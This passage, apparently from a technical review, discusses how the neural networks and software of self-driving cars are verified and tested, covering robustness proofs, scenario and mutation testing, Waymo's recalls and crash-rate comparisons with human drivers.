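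At each sampled position (133 of them on the arterial road), the verifier cut the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and bounded how far the disturbance could move the steering away from the same network's steering on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues then averaged these deviations over the route. The property holds if the average deviation stays within the limit whatever strength applies at each position. Testing every combination of just ten strengths per position would take $10^{133}$ drives, while the proof takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. With four pieces instead of 16, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the limit, too high to prove the property.

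They also drove three simulated laps in each condition at full strength. The table combines both results.

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | proved | left the lane | left the lane |
| Highway, all four conditions | proved | proved | proved |
| Arterial, clear only | left the lane | left the lane | left the lane |
| Arterial, all four conditions | stayed in lane, no proof | stayed in lane, no proof | proved |

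The method proved 5 of these 12 cases. Ghalan and colleagues also list four clear-weather cases as certified, but they point out that these are trivial because clear weather is the reference, so the deviation is zero by definition. The car stayed in its lane in all five proved cases. That agreement is encouraging, but less so on the highway, where the researchers chose $T$ by looking at when laps began to go wrong. They report that the highway verdicts don't depend on the exact value.

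Fog and night have no proof because the limit can be exceeded, not because the bounds are loose. For both, Ghalan and colleagues found strengths, different at each position, that push the average to about 1.2 times the limit. But these strengths all push the steering the same way, and real darkness does not come and go every 1.6 seconds along a road. No single strength applied to the whole route pushed the average over the limit.

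The average is the weakest part of the property. The limit assumes an error lasting 1.85 seconds, whereas the average covers several minutes of driving. An error ten times the limit at one of the 133 positions would raise the average by less than 8% of the limit, and errors to the left cancel errors to the right. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the car leaving the lane at one corner. In the proved low-sun case on the arterial road, the car strayed the full 2.19 feet allowed on its worst lap, while at night, where there is no proof, it never strayed more than 1.00 foot.

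Ghalan and colleagues argue that the method found failures between the tested conditions. For the arterial network trained on clear images, the average deviation was 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, so a check only at full strength would have passed both. The deviation rose to 1.01 times the limit at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. These may well be real weaknesses, but nobody has driven the network at those strengths yet. They also can't explain why the car left the lane on every lap, because those laps were driven with the conditions at full strength. A simpler explanation is that the average deviation didn't reflect whatever went wrong on those laps.

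The proofs also don't cover positions between the sampled ones or images the car would see after drifting away from the recorded path. The blends are only an approximation, because an image halfway between noon and night is not a picture of dusk. Such differences can affect the network. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog that matched CARLA's fog quite closely, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. The study omits rain because CARLA draws it partly at random, and it leaves snow and glare for future work.

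### When the camera moves

A car's camera also tilts and shifts, and pixel distance describes this badly too. Suppose the camera turns by an angle $\psi$. The pixel at horizontal position $u$ then shows what used to be at

$$u_0 = x_c + F\tan\!\Big(\psi + \arctan\frac{u - x_c}{F}\Big),$$

where $x_c$ is the centre of the image and $F$ is the focal length in pixels. (For simplicity, this follows the row through the image's centre.) With $F = 100$, a turn of 5 degrees moves the scene by 8.7 pixels at the centre and by 11.4 pixels at a point 50 pixels to the right. If a black letter on a white sign moves by that much, some pixels change from black to white, the largest change possible, although a driver would hardly notice the difference.

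*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) turns such movements into sets that a verifier can handle. A homography is the exact mapping between two views of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a road marking. The method samples each pixel's brightness at several camera angles and fits straight lines above and below the samples. The brightness might cross a line between two samples, so the method also uses a limit on how fast the brightness can change. If a pixel has brightness 100 at 0 degrees and 104 at 1 degree, and changes by at most 10 shades per degree, it can't exceed 107 in between. The method moves the lines outwards until they bound the brightness at every angle, and an existing verifier then checks the network on the resulting set of images.

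They applied this to networks from the competition, with 100 test images for each type. The table shows the percentage of images for which they proved that the answer stays correct.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |

For the digits, the share of images proved robust under yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 0% at 10 degrees. For the traffic signs, no proof succeeded. However, 178 checks across all the movements tested ran out of time without finding a failure, and the networks may be robust in some of those cases. Using mirrored content instead of the black borders that appear when an image shifts made no difference.

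The winner proved 93 of 100 instances on the competition's own camera-movement set. This much higher success rate is for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which are smaller than the movement of a car's camera when someone shuts the door.

The mathematics also assumes a flat scene with nothing blocking the view. If the camera only turns, the mapping is exact for any scene, because nearby objects do not shift relative to distant ones. If the camera moves sideways, a pedestrian may cover or reveal part of a parked car behind them, which a homography can't describe.

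### A guarantee from random noise

For networks too large to verify with bounds, randomized smoothing offers a probabilistic alternative. Instead of classifying an image once, the system classifies many copies with random noise added to every pixel and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$. Then no change $\delta$ to the image can alter the winner as long as

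$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The intuition is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the copies still get the same label.

The formula is a theorem, but the system can only estimate $p$. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With noise of 20 shades, the permitted change is then about $20 \times 2.46 = 49$. Within that limit, an attacker could change one pixel value by 49 shades, or 10,000 pixel values by less than half a shade each.

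Smoothing needs no access to the weights and works for a network of any size, but a car would have to run the network hundreds or thousands of times per frame, and the noise may hide a distant pedestrian. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote over these runs, so it does not hold if a team installs the original network without the vote. Smoothing can cover camera movement if the random changes are movements instead of pixel noise, but Durand and colleagues note that one such approach requires a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

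### From the network to the car

A proof shows only that a network satisfies the property someone specified. Ghalan and colleagues compare each network with its own steering in clear weather, so a network that steered off the road in the same way in every condition would pass. Detecting this fault requires separate drives in clear weather. A team that retrains the network has to redo the proof, just as it has to redo the tests.

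Even a well-chosen property of the network does not show that the car is safe, because the effect of an error depends on the controller, the speed and the distance to other vehicles. Perception contracts are an attempt to connect the two. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a map $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$ of the car, the set of estimates that perception may produce. Let $h(x,e)$ be the network's estimate in environment $e$, $g$ the controller, $f$ the car's motion and $R$ a set of safe states. The contract has to satisfy two conditions for every $x$ in $R$:

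$$h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad\text{(conformance)}, \qquad f\big(x, g(M(x))\big) \subseteq R \quad\text{(correctness)}.$$

Suppose a car is 0.3 metres from the lane centre, and the contract allows errors of up to 0.2 metres. Conformance requires the network's estimate to lie between 0.1 and 0.5 metres in all weather the contract covers. Correctness requires the controller to keep the car in its lane for every estimate in that range. Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the physics of the car, which they can write down. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping, automated drone landing and formation flight.

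Conformance, by contrast, concerns the network and real images. In the lane-keeping work, researchers checked it against recorded data but did not prove it. The car is therefore guaranteed to stay in its lane only if the network's errors stay as small as they were in that data.

Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the car is driving. The true state is then unknown, so they reverse the map and ask which true states could have produced the current estimate. If the network reports a gap of 30 metres and the possible gaps run from 22 to 35 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 22. They tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had broken its safety rule. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made the corrected trips only 2.8% longer on average. (All 45 were known failures, so the 73% is a rate of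 repair and does not estimate how safe the car is overall.)

They attributed the other 12 failures to contracts that did not fully conform, meaning the true state could lie outside the set the system had learned from data. Proving conformance would require a mathematical description of every image the camera could take in each state and kind of weather. Researchers can now write such a description for a flat sign or a blend of two simulated pictures, but not for a snowy street with pedestrians.

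## Covering driving situations instead of neurons

Engineers can easily list "snow" and "pedestrians" as conditions to test, although nobody can yet list every image a camera might take on a snowy street with pedestrians. Such a list of conditions describes the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which engineers intend an automated vehicle to drive. Coverage then means the share of this domain that the tests have reached, instead of the share of neurons they have activated. Gaps in coverage are also much easier to interpret. If no test has included fog on a ramp, for example, engineers know to test that next.

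### Ten factors with five values each

Engineers first choose the factors that might affect the driving, then divide each into values. Five of the factors might look like this:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | freeway, ramp, main road, side street, car park |
| Weather | clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow |
| Light | day, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Nearest road user | none, car, lorry, cyclist, pedestrian |
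| Temporary change | none, cones, closed ramp, officer directing traffic, stopped school bus |

A test takes one value from each row. With ten factors of this kind, the number of combinations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

If each simulated test takes a minute, one computer would need more than 18 years to test every combination, while 1,000 computers would finish in a week. With twenty factors, there are 95 trillion combinations, and the same 1,000 computers would need about 181,000 years.

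Combinatorial testing, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied to image transformations, makes the number manageable by covering combinations of only a few values at a time. Pairwise coverage is the share of all pairs of values, taken from two different factors, that occur together in at least one test:

$$C_2(T) = \frac{\text{pairs of values that occur in } T}{\binom{10}{2}\cdot 5^2}, \qquad \binom{10}{2}\cdot 5^2 = 45 \cdot 25 = 1{,}125.$$

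Any two factors have 25 pairs of values, and a test contains only one of those pairs, so full coverage needs at least 25 tests. Each test covers 45 pairs of values, one for each combination of two factors, so 25 tests would be enough if no pair occurred twice.

A suite of 25 tests cannot cover every pair of values for ten factors. Each pair would have to occur exactly once and each value in five tests, so any given test would share its weather with four others, its road with four others, and so on. These groups of four could not overlap, because two tests with the same weather and the same road would repeat a pair. Ten factors would therefore require 40 other tests, and there are only 24. The minimum is somewhat higher than 25, but a few dozen tests are enough.

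Pairwise coverage leaves out most combinations of three or more values. Suppose a car fails only when heavy rain, an unlit road and cones occur together. A suite may include each pair of these conditions in a separate test and still miss the failure. There are 15,000 combinations of three values. Each test contains 120 of them, so 40 tests cover at most 4,800, or 32%. Covering all of them takes at least 125 tests.

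A more basic limitation is that one value can stand for very different scenes. "Cones" could mean a neat row in daylight or three cones that a lorry has knocked over. Values also describe a single moment, so they don't distinguish a pedestrian who waits from one who steps out after the car has started moving. A factor that nobody thought of is missing from the denominator of the coverage score, so leaving it untested never lowers the score. Some combinations, such as a closed freeway ramp in a car park, cannot occur, and engineers have to remove them by hand or with logical rules.

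### From road recordings to simulated near-crashes

Scenario-based testing also tests how a driving situation unfolds over time. Engineers take a manoeuvre from recorded traffic, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, and describe it with a few numbers instead of a full recording. For a cut-in, two of the most important numbers are the gap $g$ to the other car when it enters the lane and how much slower that car is moving, $v$. The recordings show which values occur on real roads, and a simulator can run the manoeuvre with many other values.

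Most of these variations are harmless, so engineers search for the dangerous ones. If $\theta$ stands for the scenario's numbers and $d(\theta,t)$ for the distance between the cars at time $t$, the search looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{t}\; d(\theta,t).$$

Suppose that the car under test reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The smallest gap during the manoeuvre is $g - 0.5v - v^2/12$. Starting from an ordinary cut-in, a search that keeps each change which brings the cars closer might go like this:

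| Gap at cut-in | Speed difference | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m/s | 15.4 m |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 6.7 m |
| 20 m | 12 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 15 m | 12 m/s | crash |

The near-crash in the third row counted as a pass, but it still guided the search towards the crash, which a pass-or-fail result alone would not have done.

Some crashes are not the car's fault. A perfect driver who braked at once at 8 metres per second squared would need 9 metres to lose those 12 metres per second, so the crash in the last row was avoidable, but it would not have been with a gap of 8 metres. A search that ignores this will increasingly find situations in which no driver could have done better.

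Recordings contain few crashes, and the other road users in them don't react to the simulated car. If that car brakes earlier than the original did, the vehicle behind may drive straight through it, because that vehicle only repeats its recorded path. Simulators can instead use models of road users that react, but the results then depend on how realistic those models are.

### How far a simulated failure carries over

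A crash in simulation may not happen on a real road, because the simulated tyres may grip too little, the other drivers may be too aggressive, or the rendered images may differ from what a camera would record. Small differences in images can matter a lot, as they did with the two similar kinds of artificial fog Ghalan and colleagues tried.

Some simulators skip rendering and give the planner a list of objects directly. This is a reasonable way to test the planner, but it doesn't test the camera network, so a car that passes many such tests may still fail to detect a cyclist at dusk.

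Searching for crashes makes simulator errors a bigger problem. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 would cause a real crash, and another one in 1,000 causes a crash only because of an error in the simulator. A good search finds both kinds, so half of the crashes it finds are false alarms. An engineer who changes the car to pass those false alarms may make it drive worse on real roads.

The most direct way to check whether simulated results hold in reality is to repeat a sample of scenarios on a closed track, with dummies instead of people. If 12 of 20 simulated failures also occur on the track, the estimated transfer rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. The sample should also include simulated passes, because missing a real failure is more dangerous than reporting a false one. The transfer rate depends on the simulator, the car and the kind of failure, so no single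 rate holds for all driving systems. For example, a missed braking point may transfer well if the simulator models the brakes accurately, while the transfer of a misread sign depends on the rendering.

Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, notes that the CARLA simulator can produce different outcomes from the same scenario because of rounding errors and software scheduling. A crash in a single run is therefore weak evidence even about the simulated car.

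### Weighting situations by how often they occur

A list of combinations doesn't show how common each one is. Every value in a pairwise suite has to appear at least five times, once with each value of every other factor. In a suite of 40 tests, at least an eighth would include snow, even for a city where it falls on 1% of days.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this makes the results of combinatorial testing invalid for systems based on machine learning. Since such systems will always make some errors, what matters is the error rate in actual use. If $p_z$ is the share of use that falls in situation $z$ and $a_z$ is the accuracy there, the overall accuracy is

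$$A = \sum_z p_z\, a_z.$$

In an example with pet photographs, a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers worked carefully, but their results were off because neither sample matched the actual ratio.

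Wiesbrock proposes describing the design domain with a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). An ontology is a formal list of the things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. A PEON also records how often each value occurs.

These frequencies do not determine how often combinations of factors occur. If it snows during 5% of driving time and winter is 25% of the year, all the snow could fall in winter, or three quarters of it could fall in other seasons, as it would if snow and season were independent. Engineers therefore also state how one factor depends on another, and an algorithm calculates probabilities for the combinations. The usual alternative is to fill in a table of conditional probabilities for every factor, but these tables become unmanageable in a large domain and need many corrections whenever someone adds a value.

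Testers can then draw scenes at random from the model and calculate when to stop. For instance, 2,995 independent tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This stopping rule is more meaningful than a coverage percentage if the model's probabilities are right. If the engineers underestimate how often the car will meet roadworks, the result will be too optimistic. Also, Wiesbrock's worked example is a train that has to detect obstacles on its track, which is simpler than driving on a city street.

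The criticism of combinatorial testing is right for estimating an error rate but overstated for finding failures. If closed freeway lanes appear in one scene out of 10,000, a representative sample of 10,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. A tester who wants to know whether the car handles closed lanes should stage many such scenes. The formula above allows this, because testers can measure $a_z$ with as many tests as they like and then weight it by $p_z$.

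The domain also can't be divided into finer cells indefinitely. Wiesbrock handles this with a uniformity hypothesis, the software-testing assumption that a system behaves the same way on all inputs in one cell. The assumption is hard to justify for a neural network, since adversarial inputs can lie right beside inputs that pass.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Shin instead asks how testers can know that their scenarios would reveal a fault if the car had one. Mutation testing, an old technique for ordinary software, checks this by experiment. Testers plant a small fault in a program, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and run the tests again. They call the faulty version a mutant, and a test "kills" it if the test's result changes. A mutant that survives all the tests is evidence of a gap in them.

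Earlier tools for neural networks planted faults by disturbing weights or removing neurons. Shin, of the University of Sheffield, proposes planting them in the messages between a car's modules instead. Each fault would last for a limited time and might delete a detected pedestrian, add a phantom object or shift a vehicle's position. Engineers would derive the faults from a hazard analysis, which starts with the accidents they want to prevent and works back to the commands and missing information that could cause them.

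Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. The planted fault hides a stationary obstacle for one second, during which the car covers 15 metres.

| Scenario | With the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | nothing changes | not killed |
| Obstacle 60 m ahead | the car brakes later but stops in time | weakly killed |
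| Obstacle 30 m ahead | 15 m remain and the car crashes | strongly killed |

A weak kill means the fault changed the steering or braking, and a strong kill means it also broke a safety rule that the car obeyed without the fault. Shin requires at least one strong kill for each fault that any test has weakly killed. If a fault has only weak kills, a search like the one for near-crashes could move the obstacle closer until the car hits it.

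Shin's method treats a fault as harmless if no test weakly kills it. A suite made up entirely of drives on empty roads would never weakly kill a fault that hides obstacles, so the method would not count that fault against the suite. Testers could also end up looking for a strong kill that doesn't exist. If a well-designed car slows slightly when an object disappears but always stays safe, the fault counts as weakly killed even though no test can strongly kill it.

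The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments. Shin lists as an open problem whether tests that catch these simple planted faults also catch complicated real ones. There is evidence that they do in ordinary software, but to find out for driving systems, researchers would first need a good public catalogue of real faults. The work would also take a lot of computing, because the scenarios must be run for every fault, and several times if the simulator's results vary.

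Its main advantage over scenario coverage is that it can show when a covered situation is badly tested. A test suite with an obstacle 60 metres ahead covers "stationary obstacle", but it does not test what happens when detection fails at 30 metres.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lane

Any list of freeway driving situations should include closed ramps and lanes, but Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with them for much of 2026. On April 11 and 19, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix a total of six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo described these 13 events in a filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

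All 13 events happened on just three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so there may be far fewer distinct faults than events. The number of events could also grow quickly, because every further car that reaches the closure may make the same mistake.

According to the filing, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the car may have recognised the construction zone and entered it to avoid another hazard. A test with cones and no other hazard would not reveal that failure. Even a pairwise test suite would combine a construction zone with another hazard only if "other hazard" were listed as a separate factor.

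Waymo's software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more. It began resuming freeway service on June 25 and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another Bay Area freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, starting November 11, until the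 company shows that its corrections work. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to test there with trained specialists behind the wheel. In effect, the company removed freeways from its operational design domain. This is often the quickest safe response to a failure, and it doesn't require knowing the cause.

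Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on November 6. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

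By June at the latest, "freeway construction zone" was a situation that Waymo had named, studied and written software for, and in November its cars entered one again. Putting a situation on a list, or even passing some tests in it, does not show that the car handles it. A ramp with a closure sign and a lane with cones are different problems for a car, and each comes in many forms. (Waymo has not published which construction scenarios it tested, so nobody outside can tell whether its tests lacked the layout on Route 101 or included something close to it.)

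In the spring, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, the software might allow a car to slow and then drive into standing water. Such a car would have passed a test that checked only whether it reacted to the water.

### School buses before and after the fix

After a software release that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025, its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then sometimes set off again before the lights were off or the stop arm was back in. Waymo describes what happened in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so it sometimes concluded that the waiting car was blocking the bus.

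Shin's planted faults are meant to expose this kind of interaction. The feature for making way had not caused the problem before, and the new prediction method might have scored well when tested alone. A planted message that wrongly marked the car as blocking the bus could have revealed the danger before the release.

Between November 5 and 17, 2025, Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles to stop them from illegally passing school buses. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. In December it tested its software on school buses from the Austin school district in Texas. Yet the district reported another violation on January 12, bringing its count to 24, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

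In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate for 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The defective release was on the road for only about two months before the fix, and about a year has passed since then, so even a lower rate of violations after the fix could have produced most of the total. To compare the rates, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

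*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This may reflect a real improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it. The winter violations do show that the first fix did not solve the whole problem, and they may have had a different cause from the one Waymo corrected.

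None of this shows that a neural network was at fault. Waymo left the cause field blank in both the school-bus filing and the June construction filing. The June filing mentions a failure to recognise a construction zone, which could mean that a camera network missed the cones or that the car lacked information about a planned closure. The wrong priority between hazards could come from a trained planner or a hand-written rule. The changed prediction method behind the school-bus violations is the most likely of these to involve a network, since Waymo uses learned models for prediction, but Waymo does not name one in the filing. To settle the question, investigators would need the cars' internal records of what each component output before the car moved.

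## What road mileage, standards and safety cases add

A recall describes one kind of failure, such as Waymo's cars entering closed freeway lanes. It doesn't show how often the cars crash overall, or whether people driving the same streets would have crashed more. To find that out, researchers divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. This rate reflects the whole system, including the neural networks, backup systems and remote staff, in the traffic and weather where the cars drove.

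### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at random, at an average rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of having none in $m$ miles is $e^{-rm}$. If that probability is 5% or less and the fleet has still had no fatal crash, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below $r$. Solving for the mileage gives

$$e^{-rm} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

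An estimated 36,640 people died in US traffic in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{2.996}{1.10 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 272 \text{ million miles}$$

without a fatal crash. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles. A single quarter is a poor benchmark for a whole year, but the direction is worth noting: as people drive more safely, the test gets longer.

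Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites a 2016 paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on how many miles it would take to demonstrate reliability. The paper also argued for measures besides side-by-side comparison. Autonomous Vehicle International gives RAND's baseline as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate the formula gives a target of 275 million miles. The target has hardly changed in ten years, but the number of miles driven has grown, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

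A car twice as safe as the national average would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 272 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. A car ten times as safe as the national average would have a 74% chance of having none.

Waymo's fleet has been involved in a fatal crash. On January 19, 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killing a person in one of them. That car bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Nobody could reasonably blame the Waymo, but Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, warns against saying "no fatal crashes" when the true statement is "no at-fault fatal crashes". The human death rate includes blameless victims, so a fair comparison has to count this crash. Counting it raises the mileage required for that comparison from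 272 million to 431 million.

### When old miles stop counting

The formula assumes that every mile comes from the same distribution, with the same rate $r$, but a software update can change $r$. Suppose a fleet has driven only 20 million miles on its current release, all without a fatal crash. Those miles alone show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the national figure.

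Discarding all the miles driven on earlier software would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged. Those miles are also evidence of how well the company tests and approves releases, but for that purpose the sample size is the number of releases, not the number of miles. Ten good releases in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a one-in-four chance that the next one is bad. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of driverless miles before the release that led them to pass stopped school buses.

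A new city changes the mix of driving situations. Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Even among those cities, its rate of crashes with a reported injury ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

An attacker can create conditions that are absent from road testing. If the test routes have no adversarial posters, driving more miles on them does not show how the car would respond to one.

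### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Non-fatal crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so researchers can compare them sooner. Waymo's latest figures, through June 2026, give these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

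The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is between roughly 85% and 99%.

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that NHTSA requires every company operating automated vehicles to file. The human figures come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

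Adjusting the human crash rates for unreported crashes could change the numbers a good deal. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If it did so by dividing by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate would be 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The human rates in the other two rows are not adjusted, which probably makes the human drivers look better than they were.

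Waymo's other choice, to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, is right. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles driven. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same rate per vehicle. Nationally, the police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure overstates its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

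The benefit also varies by type of crash, since a robotaxi can avoid running a red light more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 reports from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes under manual control, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such an incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The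 Waymo cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often.

The IIHS figure is lower than Waymo's, but the two don't conflict, because the IIHS figure includes milder crashes and its data end in 2024. It is based on fewer than about 110 driverless crashes and on the companies' own descriptions. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concludes that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that current data collection would not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so nobody can calculate their crash rates, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out.

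### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has long criticised such comparisons. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* (2026), Yoshida and Koopman argue that robotaxis are still hundreds of millions of miles from showing whether they save lives. They are clearly right about deaths. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, so it does not report deaths separately.

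Yoshida and Koopman add that major software changes tend to invalidate evidence from earlier miles. Without mentioning Koopman, Waymo argues in its public FAQ that researchers who study automatic emergency braking also pool different versions, even from different manufacturers, and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. This is a good defence of averaging over past releases, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to approve the next one. Waymo says it uses a separate set of tests and a safety case for that decision.

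Critics also object to the choice of human baseline. An average driver may be drunk, texting or in an old car, and a regulator might reasonably expect a robotaxi to beat a sober driver in a new one. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than models from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars account for little of the gap. Nobody has the mileage figures for sober drivers, but if they had half as many serious crashes per mile, Waymo's three serious crashes would compare with a baseline of 29 instead of 58, still a reduction of about 90%. The baseline would have to be nearly twenty times too high to explain the whole difference.

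Robotaxis surely injure fewer people partly because they often drive empty, as some critics suspect. But airbag crashes also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty trips probably don't explain the whole reduction.

Waymo's answer is less convincing on crashes that its cars might cause without being hit. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If a robotaxi stops suddenly, a rear-end collision with it is therefore counted, but not a crash in which the driver behind swerves and hits a cyclist instead. Police data also omit vehicles that were not touched, so the method is consistent. But if robotaxis stop without reason more often than people do, the results would not include the extra harm from such crashes.

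The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds to people who distrust the data by pointing out that companies must report every serious incident and that anyone can download Waymo's records. It quotes a journalist who checks the classifications and has occasionally found errors, but who couldn't name anything obvious that Waymo should release and doesn't. This is a strong answer to the charge that Waymo is secretive about crashes, but it doesn't address Koopman's point that Waymo's results, which he considers overstated, would not apply to other companies even if they were true.

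Yoshida and Koopman's broadest objection is that the debate should not be about crash rates. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits nobody, the crash rate stays the same, even though society punishes human drivers for doing this. Harmless errors matter a lot when assessing a network's robustness, because they may be the only warning before a harmful one.

### What the standards require

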